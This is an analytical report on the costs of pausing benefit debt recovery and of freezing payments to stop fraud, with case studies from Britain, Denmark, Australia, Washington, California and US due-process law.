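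Wrongful collections are counted under W instead. If the state takes £100 from someone by mistake and later refunds it, the two payments cancel out, and the treasury loses only the interest on the refund, the staff time and any compensation. A pause avoids those costs. It also lets claimants keep any money the state would have wrongly taken and never returned.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary agency with £100 million of valid debts and an interest rate of 4 per cent. The pause is assumed to make 0.5 per cent of the debt uncollectable after three months and 15 per cent after three years.

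| Part of the cost | Three-month pause | Three-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (D × r × t) | £1.0m | £12.0m |
| Debts lost (D × u) | £0.5m | £15.0m |
| Administration (A) | £0.5m | £5.0m |
| Wrongful collections avoided (W) | −£0.1m | −£1.2m |
| Total (C) | £1.9m | £30.8m |

The second pause is 12 times as long and costs 16 times as much. Few debtors disappear in three months, but over three years some debts pass their legal time limit and some people retire, fall ill or take on other debts. An agency can look up the interest rate, but it seldom knows u, so any estimate for a long pause is much less certain.

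The formula also slightly overstates the cost of a long pause, because it includes interest on debts already counted as lost. A more exact version of the first two parts, D[1 − (1 − u)/(1 + r)^t], gives £24.4 million for the three-year pause instead of £27 million.

### Britain's pause in 2020

In spring 2020 Britain paused the recovery of debts that nobody had questioned. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Recovery of benefit overpayment suspended* announced a three-month halt, from 3 April, to the recovery of benefit overpayments, tax credit debts and Social Fund loans, an older kind of loan to people on benefits. The department wanted claimants to have more money during the pandemic and its debt staff to help with a surge of new claims.

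The DWP kept collecting Universal Credit advances, according to *Benefit Debt collection suspended #coronavirus #COVID19* (2020). So the department could stop collecting overpayments while still collecting advances, even though the same system collects both.

The pause affected many people. In February 2020, 579,000 Universal Credit claims, or 23 per cent, had deductions for overpayments, according to the welfare minister Will Quince (2020) in *Social Security Benefits*. When an MP later asked how much income the DWP had forgone over the first 12 months, the department gave no figure and replied that recovery had been "delayed rather than lost" (Parallel Parliament).

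The delay itself probably cost the state very little. Suppose each of the 579,000 claims had £1,000 of debt, and the government could borrow at 1 per cent a year, which is more than it was paying at the time. A three-month delay would have cost about £1.4 million, or £2.50 per claim.

The pause may even have been a net administrative gain, because staff moved to more urgent work. If they got new claimants paid a week sooner, they spared those households the kind of harm that late payments cause.

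"Delayed rather than lost" is a reasonable description of most of these debts, because the DWP could still deduct the money later. But some debtors will have died or become untraceable, and the answer gave no estimate of how many. The nearest official figures are for Housing Benefit, where £414 million of overpayments was recovered and £63 million written off in the year to March 2021 (Department for Work and Pensions, 2021). Those are separate debts, and the figures do not show whether the pandemic caused any of the write-offs.

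The DWP had no doubts about the debts, so it did not have to check them before restarting deductions, but the restart still took months. In a Commons exchange published by the MP Peter Aldous, Quince said that deductions had begun again on 6 July and should all be back by mid-November, which means the three-month pause would have lasted more than seven months for the last people affected.

### Denmark's frozen debts

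Denmark stopped collecting debts owed to public bodies because it could not tell which were valid, and some are still frozen 11 years later. Its tax authority, SKAT, had launched a system called EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, or "one shared collection system") in September 2013 to collect these debts, which included unpaid taxes and fines. EFI collected debts even when its own accounts module listed them as expired.

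On 8 September 2015 the government's lawyers concluded that SKAT must immediately stop all automatic collection by EFI until it could be sure that collection was lawful. The tax minister, Karsten Lauritzen (2015), told parliament that SKAT did so the same day.

Officials then tried to sort the debts. The tax ministry's *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (Skatteministeriet, 2015) counted 20.5 million claims with a face value of 74.2 billion kroner (a krone is worth roughly 11p). It classed 7.5 million of them, worth 34.3 billion kroner, as "grey", meaning that officials could not determine whether they were still legally enforceable. The ministry put the probability that they were at 81 per cent, so most of the grey debts were probably valid, but nobody knew which ones.

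Checking the grey claims one at a time made little financial sense. About 6.6 million of them were each worth 2,000 kroner or less to the state after allowing for what debtors could afford, with an average of 316 kroner. Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, found in its *Rapport om forvaltningsrevision af Skatteministeriets forvaltning af de offentlige restancer i 2018* (2019) that staff needed between 9 and 47 hours to review a single case of possible unlawful collection. Checking a grey claim may well have been quicker, but even a few hours of staff time would cost more than 316 kroner.

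In 2018 Denmark cancelled 10.6 million doubtful debt claims worth 5.3 billion kroner, an average of 500 kroner each. It is now cancelling another 6.3 million, worth 775 million kroner, according to B.T.'s *Staten dropper at indkræve små gældsposter for 775 millioner* (2026). That will leave about 2.4 million faulty claims that the state still cannot collect.

Other debts would have expired during the halt if parliament had not intervened, because SKAT had stopped taking the legal steps that prevent this. Some very probably did expire in the ten weeks before a new law took effect on 19 November 2015. The law treated debts roughly as if SKAT had renewed them in November 2018, and parliament later extended the protection to 2024.

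The law kept u down at the debtors' expense. Lauritzen (2015), in *L 18 endeligt svar på spørgsmål 10*, argued that people who paid their debts should not have to cover the debts of those who escaped payment because of a computer failure. But he refused to give citizens the same extra time to pursue their claims against the state.

### What the Danish halt cost

Danish arrears grew quickly after the halt, but collections hardly fell. The arrears in the table come from Rigsrevisionen. The amounts collected come from *Danskernes gæld* (2023), which adjusts them to 2022 levels and was published by Gældsstyrelsen, the agency that took over debt collection.

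| Year | Arrears at year end (billion kroner) | Collected during the year (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 82.7 | 7.6 |
| 2016 | 98.1 | 6.9 |
| 2017 | 108.6 | 8.6 |
| 2018 | 115.7 (September) | 8.9 |

Arrears rose from 71.9 billion kroner in June 2015 by 43.8 billion in just over three years. This increase is a poor measure of what the halt cost, because the state was adding interest of about 8 per cent a year, which on the June 2015 balance alone could account for as much as 19 billion. Arrears had also grown by 5.6 billion in 2014, while EFI was running. Lauritzen (2015), in *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131*, said it was impossible to isolate the system's effect on the total.

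The state also never expected to collect much of the added debt. In 2015 the ministry put the collectable value of the 74.2 billion kroner at 33.5 billion. By the end of 2022 the face value had risen to 152 billion, but the collectable value had risen only to 39 billion. Using the face value as D would greatly overstate the state's loss.

Collections held up because the halt was only partial. SKAT and its successor could still deduct sound debts from people's tax refunds, and they assigned staff to pursue companies with large arrears. Rigsrevisionen warned that high collections do not necessarily indicate success, because an agency can collect a large sum more easily when it has more unpaid debt to choose from.

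The tax agency thought the permanent loss (u in the formula) was small, while the auditors at Rigsrevisionen thought it was substantial. In 2018 the agency argued that the halt mainly changed when the state received its money, and that only a limited group of debtors posed a risk of real loss. Rigsrevisionen replied that companies had gone bankrupt and people had retired or built up debts they could no longer manage.

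The auditors' argument is stronger for a three-year halt than for a three-month one, and the ministry later promised to describe the consequences more accurately. But neither the auditors nor the ministry calculated the loss. A partial figure comes from the government's 2016 budget forecast, which valued the tax arrears the government expected to write off because of EFI at about 2 billion kroner, according to *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 424* (2016).

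Skatteministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 224* (2021) reports that Denmark also spent 1.3 billion kroner on a replacement system, excluding the work of cleaning up old debts. Most of this spending is attributable to EFI's faults, since the state would have needed a lawful system even if it had not stopped the old one.

Leaving EFI running would also have cost the state money. In its two years of operation, the state may have collected unlawfully from 19,418 debtors, whose cases officials then had to reopen. That is about 800 cases a month, each taking at least a day of staff time, with interest of about 8 per cent on any refund. The savings from avoiding further cases belong in W, and they would have kept growing for as long as the halt continued.

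The Danish totals are a poor guide to what a benefits agency would lose. Taxes and duties made up about 64 per cent of the debt in 2022, and businesses owed a good part of it. A business can close and leave nothing to collect, whereas a benefits agency can often deduct a debt from the claimant's next payment.

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, also seems to have kept better records than most. In November 2018, data problems had locked 16 per cent of its 18.3 billion kroner in claims, compared with 43 per cent of all public debt. A welfare agency could still have the same problem sorting valid debts from invalid ones if it lost track of when its debts expired or how it calculated them.

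### Australia's averaged debts

Australia could identify its suspect debts much more easily, because they all came from one method of calculation. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, Services Australia took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no earnings while she was claiming. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$600 every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work, so the system could calculate that she owed money.

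The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report* states that on 19 November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income unless it had other evidence. The minister responsible, Stuart Robert, called this "a refinement" that would affect a "small cohort", according to The Conversation's *Government to repay 470,000 unlawful robodebts*.

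The announcement stopped one way of calculating new debts but did not itself refund people who had already paid. Six months later, on 29 May 2020, the government said it would refund or cancel 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It estimated the cost at A$721 million, including interest and recovery fees that people had paid.

The Canberra Times' *What do I do now if I have a robodebt* reported that 373,000 people were affected. The government had up-to-date details for about 190,000 of them and would start paying them on 1 July. Refunds would average about A$1,900 a person, though some people had paid nothing and only had their debts cancelled. The government had not agreed at that stage to pay damages for the distress it had caused.

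Services Australia still could not say how many of the 373,000 had really been overpaid. Finding out would have required payslips for each fortnight, in some cases from years earlier. The government avoided this work by cancelling every debt that used averaging, but it presumably also gave up recovering some genuine overpayments. SKAT could not cancel its grey debts with a single rule, because they had no common label marking them as invalid.

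The A$721 million was not a cost of stopping, because the government was returning money it had no right to collect. An earlier halt would have left it with fewer refunds to make. An agency that includes such debts in D will conclude that it cannot afford to pause, even though those debts are the reason to pause.

### What a pause can cost the people who owe

People who owe money generally benefit from a pause in the short run. Aldous told the Commons in autumn 2020 that Britain's pause had been "a lifeline to many vulnerable people". But a pause can still cost them money, particularly if interest continues.

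In Denmark, a debt of 10,000 kroner would have grown by 2,400 kroner over three years at 8 per cent simple interest. The usual rate is now 6 per cent, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Borgere over 50 år står for halvdelen af gælden til det offentlige* (2026). Such interest passes the cost of a delay from the state to the debtor, even when the state's error caused the delay.

Some Danes could not avoid the interest by paying early. If someone sent money for a debt that officials could not confirm, the agency locked the payment and had to return it unless it could settle whether the debt was valid by a legal deadline. In *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 425*, the tax minister Jeppe Bruus (2024) acknowledged that people with such debts had been unable to pay them down. By August 2018 the agency was holding about 31,000 locked payments, worth 116 million kroner.

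Others paid debts they may never have owed, just to prove they were debt-free. B.T.'s *Millioner skal tilbagebetales efter mangeårig usikkerhed om gæld* (2026) reports that the state now expects to return about 26 million kroner to people and businesses in this position. The state will refund disputed debts of up to 5,000 kroner without an individual check, but staff will examine larger ones by hand during 2027.

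Restarting recovery can also be a shock to claimants. When the DWP resumed deductions in July 2020, it told people by letter or through their online journals, and they could ask for a deferral if they were in "real financial hardship" (Rightsnet, 2020). Claimants therefore had to read the message and ask in time.

Quince (2020) explained in *Welfare Tax Credits* that during the pause the DWP also stopped telling people about new overpayments, and HMRC stopped passing on tax credit debts. HMRC's transfers had resumed by November. A claimant's old deductions could therefore restart within a few weeks of her learning about an unfamiliar debt.

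Restarting deductions is harder on the claimant if the agency tries to recover the payments it missed. If the DWP went back to taking £60 a month from Joan, she would finish repaying three months later than planned and otherwise notice little difference. To recover the missed £180 over the next three months, it would have to take £120 a month. That is 30 per cent of her standard allowance, which exceeds the DWP's current policy limit on deductions but is within the legal ceiling.

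## Freezing payments to stop fraud

When the DWP overpays a claimant like Joan Pickering, it knows who she is and can deduct the money from her later payments. It can't do that with a fraudster who claimed in a stolen name and has no later payments. This difference is the strongest argument against always continuing to pay.

In a freeze, an agency chooses to stop payments by default while it checks which claims are genuine. This can save a lot of money, but two of the largest recent freezes stopped payments to more honest people than dishonest ones.

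### Money that does not come back

Fraudsters targeted Washington State's unemployment benefit in spring 2020. *Washington's Unemployment Benefit Programs in 2020* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2021) reports that the state's Employment Security Department (ESD) identified $647 million in fraudulent payments that year. ESD paid about $570 million of this in two weeks in May, on more than 100,000 claims.

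The fraudsters used stolen personal details to claim benefits in the names of real people, some of whom still had jobs. A new federal benefit for the self-employed and others made this easier, because applicants could confirm their own employment by ticking a box. ESD also had to backdate these claims automatically, so a first payment could cover many weeks.

By March 2021 ESD had recovered $370 million, or 57 per cent of the stolen money, which is much more than one would expect from the argument for freezing payments. Most of it came from banks that had returned suspicious payments, such as those where the name did not match the account. ESD expected to recover only about 13 per cent of the remaining $277 million. If that estimate was right, about $241 million, or 37 per cent of the stolen money, was lost for good.

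The argument therefore holds for money that the banks fail to stop. During the two worst weeks, ESD paid fraudsters an average of $41 million a day. At that loss rate, about $15 million of each day's payments was permanently lost.

### How a freeze catches honest people

In a typical fraud freeze, software or an official flags a claim, the agency holds the payment and asks the claimant for proof, and it then releases the money or refuses the claim. An honest claimant can get stuck at any of these steps.

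A hypothetical mother of two in Belfast receives £44.95 a week in child benefit at this year's rates. In summer 2025 she flies to Spain on holiday, returns through Dublin airport and drives home across the border. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a record of her leaving the United Kingdom but none of her returning. It flags her as possibly living abroad and passes her name to HMRC, which pays the benefit.

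HMRC stops a claimant's payments as soon as it opens an enquiry, then sends her a 14-page letter with 73 questions. She has a month to reply and needs documents from others, such as her children's school and her GP. If HMRC accepts her evidence, it restarts the benefit and pays what it owes her. If she has moved house and never sees the letter, HMRC ends her claim.

The last step is the most dangerous for her because the agency treats a failure to reply as an answer. People who have emigrated don't reply, but neither do people who missed the letter or gave up on the form.

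### Washington's two-day hold

ESD held all unemployment payments for two days in mid-May 2020 and again on 29 May. Between the two holds, it began reviewing every backdated claim before paying it. It also adopted an emergency rule that let it suspend payments to a suspected impostor even after the first payment had gone out.

The auditor found that ESD made no significant payments to fraudsters after the May attack. The new controls as a whole therefore probably worked, but it is hard to say how much the two-day holds contributed, because ESD had also fixed a serious weakness in its software. Before mid-May, the software finished its fraud checks the day after an application, when ESD might already have paid the claim. A hold saves money only if staff use the time to identify false claims, since otherwise it just delays the payments to fraudsters by two days.

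ESD's figures are not enough to calculate how many legitimate claimants had their payments held for each fraudulent claim it stopped. The audit does not give the number of claims due for payment on those days or the number ESD then refused as fraudulent.

Washington paid $12.5 billion in unemployment benefits between 8 March and the end of November, or about $330 million a week. In the two worst weeks, fraudsters took about $285 million a week. Even if total payments in those weeks were three times the average, more than a quarter of the money would have gone to impostors. At that level, a hold would have delayed roughly $2.50 in honest benefits for each fraudulent dollar.

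The evidence on late wages suggests that a two-day delay does most households little harm. The reviews that followed took much longer. In late March, the average wait for a first payment was nine days. By the first week of June it was 30 to 40 days, and claimants first paid in early August had waited 70 days or more. Many of them had applied in mid-May, when the new controls began.

Record numbers of claims caused part of the delay. The auditor compared Washington with six states that had similar caseloads and found that 6 per cent of Washington's regular unemployment claims took more than 70 days, against 2 to 4 per cent in the others. On nearly 700,000 claims, that difference is 14,000 to 28,000 people. Some of the difference may have other causes, but ESD plainly had too few staff to clear the claims it had stopped. It had 18 investigators in March and 75 by October. It also closed its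 main phone lines from 24 June to 17 July so that staff could process claims, which left people with fewer ways to ask why their payments had stopped.

Even in hindsight, officials disagreed about which payments were fraudulent. KPQ's *State Auditor Says Potentially $1.1 Billion in Unemployment Fraud Claims* reports that the auditor listed another $461 million in payments as questionable, but ESD said most of the ones it had checked were legitimate.

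### California's million frozen claims

California lost far more than Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *California says most halted disability claims are fraudulent* (2022) put the state's fraudulent payments since March 2020 at roughly $20 billion, or 11 per cent of the benefits it had paid. Nearly all the suspected unemployment fraud was in temporary federal programmes.

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a consultant to search nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped paying them. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reports in *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) that EDD did not send the first notices until 6 January, after it had suspended payments. Most claimants then had to prove their identity through an online service called ID.me.

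*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022) reports that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims EDD held, or 55 per cent, were legitimate. Those claimants went several weeks without payment. If the other 500,000 claims were all fraudulent, EDD held 1.2 legitimate claims for each fraudulent one it stopped.

The true ratio was probably higher, because some honest people will not have completed the identity check. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond, and others may have given up after failing to send their documents. If a fifth of the 500,000 were honest, the ratio rises to 1.75.

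EDD's other rejections show that a missing reply could prove very little. Between the start of the pandemic and June 2021, EDD rejected 3.4 million claims, nearly all because it had not received or processed documents in time. A state review in September 2020 estimated that each EDD field office had 450 pounds of unopened post. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78 per cent of cases.

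However, in January 2021 the Legislative Analyst's Office put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million, and it has not explained why its later count was lower. If the higher count is right and only 600,000 of those claims were legitimate, EDD suspended more fraudulent claims than legitimate ones, at a ratio of 0.75 legitimate claims for each fraudulent one.

The Legislative Analyst's Office thought EDD should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments, but did not estimate what this would have cost. California's average state benefit was about $330 a week, so 30 days of payments on 500,000 suspected fraudulent claims would come to about $700 million. The cost would have been lower if many of those claims had run out or were legitimate, and might have been higher if the federal benefit paid more. But it could easily have been hundreds of millions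 of dollars, most of it unrecoverable.

On the same assumptions, each week of the freeze kept $165 million from fraudsters and withheld $198 million from honest claimants, who eventually got it back. This makes the decision much closer than the 55 per cent error rate suggests. EDD could have lowered that rate by immediately freezing only the claims with the strongest signs of fraud, such as dozens of claims paid into one bank account, and writing to the other claimants before freezing their payments. It is unclear how many claims would have been in each group, because the Legislative Analyst's Office could not establish what information EDD had used to flag them.

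### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

Most parents do not have to reconfirm that they qualify for child benefit until a child turns 16, so a family that emigrates can go on receiving it for years. HMRC's checks for this started well, with a 2024 pilot that compared claimants' names with airline passenger records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended 3,656 claims in the pilot and found 2,245 of them ineligible. HMRC therefore suspended payments to about 0.6 eligible families for each ineligible one.

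Before suspending anyone in the pilot, experienced staff checked the payroll tax system for evidence that the person was still working in Britain. This check removed 527 people from consideration. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC also noticed only after the expansion began that the Home Office data covered the previous five years instead of one.

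HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had accepted 14,156 (59 per cent) as eligible and found 9,010 ineligible, a ratio of 1.6 to one, with 628 still open. It cleared 5,327 of the eligible claims through the payroll check it brought back in October. If it had run that check before suspending claims, the ratio would have been almost one to one.

The final total of 9,010 calls for some caution because a large share of it probably consists of claimants who did not reply to HMRC. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had found only 1,109 claimants non-compliant. Another 5,600 had not answered its letters or calls, and HMRC presumed they had left the country. If only the 1,109 count, HMRC had frozen payments to about 15 legitimate families for each non-compliant one.

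Failure to reply is better evidence that a family doesn't qualify here than in California, because a family that still qualifies could lose years of benefit by not replying. The final ratio of 1.6 is therefore likely to be much nearer the truth than 15. It may be slightly too high, since HMRC let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in Britain, and a few may have lied. But the January and April figures are hard to reconcile, because even if HMRC ruled against all 5,600 families that didn't reply, it must also have ruled against about 2,300 others whose payments it had apparently restored.

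Ineligible claimants are also not necessarily fraudsters. Most overpayments of child benefit happen because parents don't report a change in their circumstances, and HMRC knows who those parents are. It may struggle to collect a debt from someone in Australia, but it has a better chance of recovering the money than ESD had with an impostor.

HMRC was slow to stop the suspensions. It realised around the middle of October that something was wrong, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. If it had stopped on Friday 17 October, about 5,600 more families would have kept their payments. If the overall error rate applied to these families, about 3,300 of them were eligible.

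HMRC had cleared 76 per cent of the eligible families by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December, leaving about 1,000 still waiting. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long families waited on average. By April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. HMRC presented this as a sign that few people had been badly affected, but it paid only those who could show financial loss or distress.

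The scheme restarted in March 2026. HMRC now checks payroll records first, then writes to the family and gives them a month to reply. It suspends payment only if the family does not reply, and then allows another month before it decides. It also uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records now, and travel to Ireland no longer triggers an investigation of people in Northern Ireland. HMRC opened 50 new enquiries a week at first and doubled that to 100 in late April. The National Audit Office finished its work too early to report how many of the new suspensions were correct.

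Asking families before suspending their child benefit costs HMRC little. A month of child benefit for two children is about £195, so giving all 9,010 ineligible families a month's notice would have cost about £1.8 million. HMRC estimates that the 2025 checks saved £60 million, because most of those families would otherwise have kept receiving benefit for a long time. By giving a month's notice, HMRC could have spared nearly every eligible family a suspension and kept 97 per cent of the savings.

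### Whom to hold

The table shows what the freezes achieved. A claim counts as stopped if the agency ended it or never received proof that it was genuine, so the ratio in the last column is too low wherever honest people failed to respond.

| Freeze | Held | Later accepted as legitimate | Stopped | Legitimate held for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, all payments, May 2020 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
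| California, unemployment claims, 2020–21 | 1.1 million | 600,000 | 500,000 | 1.2 |
| Child benefit pilot, 2024 | 3,656 | 1,411 | 2,245 | 0.6 |
| Child benefit expansion, 2025 | 23,794 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 1.6 |

Washington used a blanket hold, which stops every payment. The others were targeted holds, which stop only flagged claims. An agency can also hold only new claims and payments to changed bank details. To compare these methods, suppose an agency is about to make 100,000 payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The numbers in the last two rows are guesses about how well each method would work.

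| Type of hold | Honest claimants held | Fraudulent claims held | Fraudulent claims missed | Honest held per fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 98,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 49 |
| Targeted | 1,500 | 1,400 | 600 | 1.1 |
| New claims and changed bank details | 6,200 | 1,800 | 200 | 3.4 |

A blanket hold stops every fraudulent payment without identifying which payments are fraudulent. It makes sense only for a day or two, when an agency knows it is under attack and needs time to find out where.

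How well a targeted hold works depends on how accurately it flags fraud. California did much better with its disability insurance around the start of 2022, when it found that fraudsters were posing as the medical providers who certify claims. It froze about 27,000 provider accounts and 345,000 linked claims, and kept paying other claimants about $150 million a week. The Employment Development Department's *EDD Weeds Out Disability Insurance Scammers, Verifies Legitimate Medical Providers* reported that 98 per cent of the flagged providers were likely fraudulent.

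That figure has the same weakness as the others, since EDD counted every provider who had not verified their identity, and it covers providers rather than patients. A genuine patient lost her payments if a fraudster had used her doctor's details, and CBS News reported that the freeze had stopped payments to some legitimate claimants. EDD did not give their number in its announcements, so the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent claims among the 345,000 cannot be calculated from them.

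A hold on new claims suits an attack by impostors. The fraudsters in Washington chose people who had probably never claimed before, so they had to open new claims, and ESD could have held those without interrupting payments to people already receiving benefits. But new applicants have no existing benefits to live on, and in May 2020 many had just lost their wages. ESD could have paid them for the current week and held only the backdated part. The Washington Examiner's *Security gaps cost Washington Employment Security Department millions* gives figures that average about $4,900 per known or suspected fraudulent claim, so limiting the first payment to one week would have saved most of the money.

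None of these agencies tried holding payments only when the bank details had changed. Such a hold should catch a thief who has taken over somebody else's claim, and the agency can check by phoning the claimant on the old number. In the meantime it could pay into the old account, unless the claimant has closed it or is escaping a partner who controls it. This hold would not have helped HMRC, whose payments were going to the right people at their usual banks.

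### When freezing is the better choice

Washington had good reason to stop paying for two days in May 2020. Probably more than a quarter of the money was going to fraudsters, much of it was unrecoverable, and two days was short enough for most households to manage. HMRC had much weaker grounds for stopping child benefit without notice. It estimates fraud and error at 2 per cent of child benefit spending. Its travel data picked out a much riskier group, but waiting a month before stopping their payments would have cost HMRC very little.

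The length of a freeze depends largely on how quickly the agency can check claims. Suppose it has 18 investigators, as ESD did at first, and each can clear 20 claims a day, so that together they clear 720 in two days. If the agency freezes 10,000 claims, the last claimant waits 28 working days, which is more than a month without income. The agency would do better to hold the 720 most suspicious claims and pay the rest, or to clear as many as it can automatically from records it already has, such as payroll data.

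An agency can also check the first few hundred held claims quickly and make no new suspensions if more than, say, a third turn out to be genuine. HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September 2025, before it began suspending payments to thousands of families a week. If it had paused to run the payroll check on those 2,000 cases, it would probably have discovered the problem a month earlier.

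## What the law already says about payment during a dispute

When HMRC suspended child benefit in 2025, it stopped payments before asking for evidence. American law, by contrast, has since 1970 required an agency to offer a claimant a hearing before cutting off means-tested welfare. The judges and legislators who made such rules were mostly thinking of an official who doubts one person's claim rather than software failing for thousands of people. But they still had to decide whether, by default, the claimant would go without money until the dispute ended or the state would keep paying and risk never getting the money back.

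### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case, 20 New York City residents challenged the way the city ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss it with the recipient, who then had seven days to ask a senior official to review the papers. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could argue her case in person only afterwards, at a full hearing, and received back pay if she won. State rules allowed 22 working days for the hearing and the decision, but officials admitted they did not keep to this.

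Both sides accepted that she was entitled to a hearing, but they disagreed about when. The court ruled that it had to take place before her payments stopped. It relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires governments to use fair procedures before they take away someone's property. It thought welfare was more like property than a gift. The court reasoned that an eligible person who was cut off by mistake could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that looking for food and rent money would make it harder for him to fight the decision.

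The state argued that hearings would cost too much. The court accepted that the state probably couldn't recover money paid to ineligible people before their hearings, since most of them would have nothing to collect. But it thought the claimant's need mattered more, and said the state could limit its losses by holding hearings promptly. If an ineligible person receives $200 a month, the state loses $200 if the hearing is held after one month and $1,200 if it is held after six.

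The hearing does not have to be a full trial, but the claimant must get notice of the reasons and be able to speak to the person deciding, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer if she can find one. The city ended payments to Juan DeJesus, one of the 20, because he refused counselling for drug addiction, but he said he did not use drugs. Speaking matters because an official can't easily settle that kind of disagreement by reading a file.

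Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating. He also predicted that officials, no longer able to remove people quickly, would investigate applicants for longer before accepting them, so that some needy people would never receive payments. The ruling protects only people who already receive payments, so it does leave applicants exposed, but Black's prediction is not evidence that agencies became slower to accept new claims.

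### Why disability benefits came out differently

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed an agency to stop disability benefits before a hearing. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the judgment. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that it already had enough, and his benefits ended that July.

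The court held by six votes to two that this was lawful. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person should get before the government takes something away, and American courts still use them. The table compares how the factors applied in the two cases.

| Factor | Welfare (*Goldberg*) | Disability benefits (*Mathews*) |
|---|---|---|
| What the person stands to lose | Money for food and rent, which the state pays only to people in need | Income that does not depend on need, so the person may have savings or a working partner |
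| The risk of a mistake, and how far a hearing would reduce it | High where the facts are disputed and a witness may be lying | Lower, because most decisions rest on doctors' reports that the person can see and answer in writing |
| The government's interest, including cost | Real, but outweighed | Real, and enough to tip the balance |

The court's treatment of the first factor is the least convincing. It acknowledged that a person who appealed would wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, and that someone too disabled to work could hardly take a job in the meantime. But it expected other welfare programmes to help anyone who fell into poverty. Justice William Brennan called this speculation in his dissent. After the Eldridges' benefits stopped, a lender had foreclosed on their home and creditors had repossessed their furniture, so the parents and children were sleeping in one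 bed.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Officials later reversed between 3.3 and 58.6 per cent of decisions, depending on the method of counting. The low figure counts every decision that was not appealed as correct, while the high one covers only claimants who reached a late stage of appeal and probably had stronger cases than most. The court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add medical evidence during an appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had been careless. That reasoning is fair to the official, but a claimant who proved with a later X-ray that she had been disabled all along had still gone without her benefits.

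The same three factors could lead to different results for different parts of an automated system. Canceling means-tested payments over a suspected undeclared partner is much like *Goldberg*, because the claimant is poor and the facts are disputed. Adjusting a pension using a reliable record of the recipient's age is closer to *Mathews*.

### Unemployment benefits during an employer's appeal

California used to stop a worker's unemployment benefits automatically when her former employer appealed an official's finding that she was eligible, and it withheld them until a referee decided the case. Judith Java and Carroll Hudson lost their benefits this way in 1969, after their employers said they had dismissed them for misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971).

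They did so without deciding whether it was unconstitutional. Federal law requires states to run their schemes so as to pay unemployment benefits in full "when due". The court held that a benefit is due once an official has allowed it, provided that both the worker and the employer had notice and a chance to give their side. Appeals typically delayed payment by seven weeks, and unemployed Californians were out of work for about nine weeks on average. Many people would have received the money only when they were about to find another job, which defeats the purpose of replacing lost wages.

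By the court's figures, the state decided 5,526 employers' appeals in 1968. Employers won 2,602 and workers won 2,924. The suspension therefore withheld benefits from roughly 1.1 eligible people for each ineligible one, close to the 1.2 in California's fraud freeze half a century later.

The state recovered about 65 per cent of what it paid by mistake, mostly by deducting it from later claims. Assuming every appeal took seven weeks and everyone's benefit was the same, the state would have permanently lost about 6,400 weeks of benefit if it had kept paying, whereas suspending payments delayed about 20,500 weeks of benefit for people entitled to them.

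When their employers appealed, Hudson won and Java lost, so the *Java* ruling protects payments to some people who turn out not to qualify. In June 1971 the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1126* (1971) told every state about the ruling. The ruling gives less help to applicants still waiting for a first decision, which in California usually came at an interview about three weeks after they applied.

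### Asking for payments to continue

Later American rules go further than *Mathews* required. Since January 1983, a person in Eldridge's position has been able to keep receiving disability benefits until a judge within the agency decides the appeal, under the Social Security Administration's *Continued benefits pending appeal of a medical cessation determination*. The person must appeal and ask for the payments to continue, normally within 10 days of receiving the notice.

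SNAP (the food benefit) and Medicaid have similar rules. *7 CFR § 273.15* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) covers SNAP. For Medicaid, *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* (eCFR, 2026) requires every state's hearings to meet the standard set in *Goldberg*.

| Benefit | What the claimant must do | Deadline | If she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | Ask for a hearing; payments then continue unless she declines them | The end of the notice period, at least 10 days from posting | The state must claim back the excess |
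| Medicaid | Ask for a hearing | Before the change takes effect, usually at least 10 days after the notice | The state may recover the cost of the extra services |
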